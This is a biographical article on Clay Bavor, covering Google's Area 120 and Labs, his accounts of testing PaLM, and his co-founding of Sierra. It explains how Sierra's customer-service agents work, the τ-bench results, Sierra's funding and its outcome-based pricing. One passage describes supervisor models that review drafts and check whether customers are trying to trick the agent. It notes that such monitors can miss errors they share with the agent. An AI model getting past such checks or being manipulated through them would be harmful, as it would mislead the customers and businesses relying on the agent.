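Area 120 had existed since 2016, and its successes included GameSnacks, a collection of browser games. In September 2022 Google halved Area 120, which had 14 projects at the time, according to 9to5Google's *Google scales back Area 120 by half, refocuses on ‘AI-first’ projects*. A spokesperson said the incubator would move towards projects that built on Google's investment in AI, BusinessTech's *Google cuts funding, jobs at new idea incubator* (2022) reported.

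Engadget's *Google lays off most employees part of its Area 120 incubator* reported that most of Area 120's remaining staff lost their jobs in January 2023, when Google's parent company Alphabet cut about 12,000 positions. Bavor wrote to the incubator's members that only three projects would continue. Android Police named two of them, Aloud, which dubbed videos into other languages, and Checks, which helped with privacy compliance. Elias Roman, a managing partner at Area 120, took over what was left of the incubator, along with several AI products.

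Bavor wrote that Google needed an "opinionated and focused" approach to new products. This reversed Area 120's founding idea of letting employees choose what to work on. A former member told The Verge that the incubator had never had a clear mission from Pichai. Other divisions could also delay its launches, and their employees would not earn promotions by helping. These problems began well before Bavor took over. The former member also criticized Bavor's new strategy, calling it a "hammer looking for nail" and predicting that Labs would produce little besides technology demonstrations.

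NotebookLM, a Labs product, uses a language model to answer questions about documents that the user supplies, and it can turn them into a spoken discussion called an Audio Overview. Pichai (2024) told employees in *The AI opportunity* that the feature had gone viral. The writer Steven Johnson joined Labs in 2022 to help develop what became NotebookLM, so the work began while Bavor was in charge, though that does not mean the idea was his. Google first showed the product publicly in May 2023, two months after Bavor left.

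### Bavor and Google's language models

Bavor has said that Labs was using many large language models in early applications before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He described his own encounters with Google's models to Sequoia Capital in 2024, after he started an AI company.

The first was with Meena, a chatbot that Google described in a 2020 paper. Bavor recalled trying a prototype before then and having an "uncanny sense" that someone or something was on the other side.

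The second was in mid-2022, when he and colleagues tested whether PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), could reason by analogy. By his account, they asked it to explain black holes in three words, and the response was "Black holes suck." When they asked it to explain the 2008 financial crisis using film references, the response compared the crisis to *Inception*, a film about dreams within dreams, but with debt within debt.

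Bavor took the second answer as a sign that PaLM had understood how banks packaged debts inside other debts and had looked for a film with the same structure. That is a reasonable reading, and the answer is much better evidence of understanding than the first, an old joke that PaLM could easily have learned from its training text. But Bavor was recalling two memorable successes about two years later, and people tend to forget dull answers, so the story is better evidence of what impressed him than of how reliable PaLM was.

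Bavor seems to have seen the change coming. Ravi Gupta, one of the podcast's hosts, remembered Bavor telling him, before ChatGPT came out, that people would one day make a film just by describing a scene. Gupta is a friend of Bavor's, so he is not a neutral witness.

### Labs and AR after Bavor

The Verge reported in January 2022 that Bavor's group was developing an AR headset, code-named Project Iris. After Google announced Bavor's departure in 2023, it reportedly split its AR work between its devices division and the division responsible for Android, according to Android Police. Business Insider reported in June 2023 that Google had dropped Project Iris. Google still had an agreement to supply software for Samsung's headsets, relying on other manufacturers as it had with Daydream. The first of these headsets, the Galaxy XR, went on sale in October 2025.

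Labs still existed in April 2024, when Google's note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, included it in the remit of James Manyika, who also oversaw Google Research. It has become a public brand after all. By September 2026, Google's blog had a section for Labs, which is listed beside Google DeepMind in the menu on the page for Miller's *Reimagining Chicago’s Thompson Center for the next generation* (2026).

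## Co-founding Sierra and his role there

Bavor left Google to start Sierra with Bret Taylor, whom he had known since they were both in Google's Associate Product Manager programme. They had kept in touch through a poker group. Bavor told Sequoia Capital that Sierra came out of their meeting in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Robison (2024), in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million*, puts it slightly later, reporting that Bavor invited Taylor to lunch in Palo Alto just after Taylor resigned as co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce in January 2023, and that they had decided to start a company by the end of the afternoon. Robison may be using the date the resignation took effect instead of the date Taylor announced it.

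Bavor announced the move on LinkedIn in February 2023, according to a profile on the website YesPress, and left Google in March. His work with language models at Labs had already given him a hunch that something big was coming, which he said ChatGPT clarified. He also remembered OpenAI's image generator DALL·E producing pictures of chairs that looked like avocados.

Sierra launched publicly on 13 February 2024 with about 30 employees and $110 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Benchmark. Its first clients included WeightWatchers, the satellite radio company SiriusXM, the speaker maker Sonos and the footwear brand OluKai. Sierra built each client's agent itself, whereas many software companies would have sold the tools to build one. Bavor told Robison that "most people just want to buy a couch" rather than buy lumber and fabric and make one.

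### How a Sierra agent handled a return

Bavor explained the system in useful detail to Sequoia Capital in 2024, though nobody pressed him very hard because Ravi Gupta, one of the hosts, sat on Sierra's board. Suppose a customer writes that her new shoes don't fit.

A developer, who in 2024 usually worked for Sierra, has already described the agent's job in Sierra's own programming language, including the goal, the steps, the exceptions and the guardrails, which are limits on what the agent may say or do. Part of the work is finding out the client's real rules, which often only a few long-serving employees know. For example, a shop might advertise 30-day returns but give returning customers 45 days. The agent has to apply the unwritten rule without revealing it to a customer who asks.

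When the message arrives, the software looks up the woman's shoe order in the client's records, because a language model could not have learned where her shoes are from its training text. It then makes several calls to language models, sometimes as many as ten, each with its own instructions. One call might sort the request, another plan the next step and another draft a reply. Sierra divided the work this way because an early prototype, given the five steps of a return, skipped to the fifth and tried to send back an invented order for a customer called John Doe.

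Before the customer sees the draft, it is checked by supervisor models, which are further model calls with instructions to act as a reviewer. They check whether the draft is accurate, whether it gives medical or financial advice, and whether the customer is trying to trick the agent into saying something it shouldn't. The agent can then approve the return in the client's system, or hand the conversation to a person if it cannot finish the job. *Rise of the AI Architect* (Bavor and Fanelli, 2025) describes an early success that Sierra and one client celebrated, when the agent answered the phone, arranged for replacement shoes and supplied a return label.

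A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so it is harder to test than ordinary software. Sierra keeps hundreds or thousands of conversation snippets for each client and replays them to check that a change has not made the agent worse. By 2025 it was also running tens or hundreds of thousands of simulated conversations before an agent went live, with AI playing the customers.

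The client's staff review real conversations after launch. Sierra weights the sample towards ones that probably went wrong, because reviewers learn little from a hundred good ones. If a reviewer notes that the agent misread the warranty policy, Sierra corrects the agent and adds a test for that mistake. One client had a team reviewing a couple of hundred conversations a day.

Bavor said that one client's agent resolved more than 70% of incoming inquiries, and that customers rated Sierra's agents about 4.5 out of 5, in some cases higher than human staff. He acknowledged that the comparison is unfair to human staff, who get the hardest cases and angriest customers.

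### Ghostwriter and Horizon

Two products released in 2026 changed who builds the agents and how long the agents work on a task. Taylor (2026) announced Ghostwriter, an agent for building agents, on 25 March. Clients can now build their own agents by describing what they want in ordinary language.

Ghostwriter also does much of the work of improving an agent. According to Sierra's *Agents as a Service*, it analyses real conversations, finds possible improvements, tests them and prepares them for review. The same post describes the whole cycle, including release, as automatic, so it is unclear how much a human reviewer still decides.

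Horizon followed on 16 July. The shoe return took one conversation, but a Horizon agent can pursue a goal for weeks or months, such as booking a specialist appointment or getting a loan approved. *Sierra Horizon* (Stone, 2026) explains that the agent keeps the history of earlier conversations and the customer's preferences. It can also make the first contact. Bavor and Taylor called Horizon Sierra's most significant expansion since the launch. It moves the company from answering people who want help towards selling to people who may not have asked, some of whom will welcome the contact less.

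### τ-bench

Sierra's researchers published τ-bench in 2024 to measure how reliably agents deal with customers. The name, pronounced "tau-bench", stands for tool, agent and user. Bavor said earlier tests of agents typically set a single task and checked whether the agent did it. In τ-bench, a second language model plays a customer, who may be grumpy or confused, and the agent has to ask questions, follow the company's rules and use tools that change a mock database. The test checks whether the database ended up in the right state, regardless of how the conversation got there.

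The best model of the time, working without Sierra's extra software, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline reservation tasks. The researchers also ran each retail task eight times, and the model got about 25% of the tasks right all eight times.

Bavor told Sequoia Capital that 25% is 0.61 to the eighth power, which is actually about 0.019, or roughly 2%. The 25% came from the tests, and it is much higher than 2% because tasks differ in difficulty. The multiplication would work only if the model had the same 61% chance on every task.

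Suppose instead that the model always succeeds on 22% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 78%. Its average success rate is 22% plus half of 78%, which is 61%. It succeeds in all eight runs on every easy task, and has a one in 256 chance of doing so on each of the others. The harder tasks therefore add 0.3 percentage points, and the eight-run figure is about 22%. This is close to the real result, though the real tasks surely didn't divide so neatly into two levels of difficulty.

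The difference matters to a company deciding whether to use an agent. The company could not trust the agent with anything if failures were spread evenly, but if they are concentrated in certain tasks, it can identify those tasks through testing and give them to people. Bavor's broader point, that the models of 2024 were too unreliable to put in front of customers on their own, still holds despite the slip.

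Those scores are old and don't show how a late-2026 model would do. AI Engineer describes later versions of the benchmark that also test whether agents can find information in documents and handle phone calls with interruptions, noise and bad connections.

### Valuation and revenue

Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), signed by Taylor and Bavor, announced on 23 November that the company was raising $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, noted that this was almost double the figure from May. The data on earlier rounds below come from the research firm Sacra.

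| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Announced February 2024 | $110 million | Nearly $1 billion |
| October 2024 | $175 million | $4.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion |
| May 2026 | $950 million | $15.8 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.75 billion | $30 billion |

Revenue has grown faster than the valuation this year. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026), Sierra reported $150 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its current subscriptions and repeating contracts. Sierra says its ARR passed $400 million in October. Investors therefore valued the company at about 105 times its ARR in May and no more than 75 times in November, so they still expect a great deal of further growth.

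All the revenue figures come from Sierra. ARR also suits Sierra less well than it suits a company with fixed subscriptions, because much of what Sierra's clients pay depends on how many cases the agents resolve. The November announcement did not include profit or loss.

Taylor and Bavor used the same post to answer the worry that AI is a bubble. They argued that some of the oldest and most regulated companies are adopting it fastest, and listed BNY, Cigna and JPMorganChase among their clients. Some of this use is clearly substantial. *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes the insurer's plans. But a client list shows only that big companies are buying AI, and whether it is a bubble depends on whether they will earn enough from it to keep paying.

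### Paying for results

Sierra usually charges when its agent achieves an agreed result, such as a resolved case or a saved subscription. Bavor argues that this gives both sides the same incentive. Sierra earns more by resolving more cases, and the client wants to send it more cases because an ordinary support call costs about $12 or $13. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* adds that a rival charging for each employee who uses its software loses money if its AI reduces the number of employees, a conflict of interest that Sierra avoids.

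It is hard to decide what counts as a result. Morgan notes in *Is Bret Taylor’s Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?* that a case can look resolved just because the conversation has ended. An agent might also do 90% of the work before passing the customer to a person. Sierra therefore agrees on the criteria with each client beforehand. This should prevent most arguments over the bill, but the customer with the problem has no say in the criteria.

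In November 2026, Bavor said that a Sierra agent had doubled mammogram bookings for a healthcare provider. Health Data Management's *Sierra says an AI agent doubled mammogram bookings* (2026) noted that he did not name the provider or say how many of the patients had the screening. Bookings are easy to count, but a patient who books may still not be screened if the clinic is too far away or her insurance won't cover it.

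He also said that Sierra charges "if and only if" the result happens. Sierra's written terms are looser. Unresolved conversations are free "in most cases", and the company may charge per conversation for simple jobs such as directing callers to the right department. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) concedes that paying for results works only when the software does the job largely by itself and clearly caused the result.

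That second condition is harder to meet for saved subscriptions than for returns. Some people who call to cancel would have stayed anyway, so the client needs a comparison group to know how many the agent persuaded. The caller's interests may also differ from the client's. Bavor was proud of how well Sierra's agents kept people from cancelling, but a caller who has made up her mind may just want to leave. Horizon makes attribution even harder, because many other things can influence a sale over several months.

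### His title and duties

Sierra lists Bavor as "Co-Founder" and describes his jobs at Google but not his current duties. It gives Taylor the same title, although Robison and Stone both identify Taylor as chief executive.

Other listings give him different titles. London Tech Week's *Clay Bavour*, which misspells his name, lists him as chief technology officer, and NeuronFeed lists him as president. HumanX listed him only as co-founder for its September 2026 conference. Without confirmation from Sierra, co-founder is the only title safe to use.

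Built In reports that Bavor and Taylor hold regular business reviews with people in a programme for early-career staff. Bavor also represents the company at conferences and signs its major announcements with Taylor. None of this shows how the two founders divide decisions.

### His views on AI

Bavor said in 2024 that hallucination, when a model states something false as if it were true, was still unsolved despite a lot of progress in the industry. He cited Air Canada, whose chatbot had invented a generous refund policy for bereaved travellers. The airline refused to honour it and lost in court. By 2025 he was saying that Sierra could set the exact wording where the law required it, an approach that can't be used for open conversation. *Sierra's Partnership with Plaid*, by the analyst firm Futurum, says that one thing to watch is whether Sierra or its clients report measurable improvements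 in hallucination rates. Measured rates would be more persuasive than Bavor's description of the safeguards.

His best-known remedy is more AI, which he called "the solution to many problems with AI." He argued that language models are better at spotting errors in their output than at avoiding them, much as a person catches mistakes by rereading an email. A year later he said "most" instead of "many." The idea is sound as long as the AI supervisor doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent gets 5 drafts in 100 wrong and the supervisor catches four of them, only one error gets through. But if both rely on the same out-of-date returns policy, the supervisor may catch none.

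Bavor predicted in 2025 that "AI architect" would be one of the fastest-growing occupations of the next five years. An AI architect manages a company's agent and decides how it should sound and what it should achieve. He was most excited about customer service staff moving into the role, because they know what good service looks like. He compared it to the webmaster of the early web, but admitted that people rarely use that title now.

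The larger objection is that a client may need a few architects, but the savings come largely from needing fewer people to answer the phone. Contrary Research describes companies using Sierra to replace support that depends on human labour, and Sierra itself tells buyers that a good agent should significantly cut the number of contact-centre software licences they need.

In July 2026 Bavor discussed demand for AI on the podcast 20VC. 20VC's *Clay Bavor, Sierra Co-Founder* (2026) lists topics including why demand for frontier AI, the most capable models, will be unlimited, and the $100,000 budget that every engineer will soon need for tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. It also lists rising token costs. A month earlier, Sierra had called the falling cost of AI the clearest trend in technology. Both can be true if a given ability gets cheaper while companies use more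 of it and keep moving to better models.

In *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier*, Tunguz gives the best reason to doubt that all the demand will be for frontier models. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are becoming good enough for many jobs, and companies such as Coinbase and Cursor are switching to them. Tunguz adds that these companies spend the savings on more tokens, which supports Bavor's view of demand for AI in general but not for the most expensive models. Sierra's own practice is another reason for doubt, since Bavor said in 2024 that small models could do some of its tasks better, faster and more cheaply.

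He also remains interested in headsets. In 2025 he said that glasses and other wearables would be the best devices for a personal AI assistant, because it could see and hear what its owner does without anyone having to take out a phone. An assistant gives people a better reason to wear a device all day than Daydream did, but they still have to be willing to wear it on their face.

Bavor does not appear to have publicly discussed how governments should regulate AI or the risk that it could cause a catastrophe. Neither subject comes up in the Sequoia interview, the conversation with Fanelli or the November 2026 funding announcement. The closest topic, from 20VC's list, is China's AI advantage and the debate over distillation, which means training one model on another's output.
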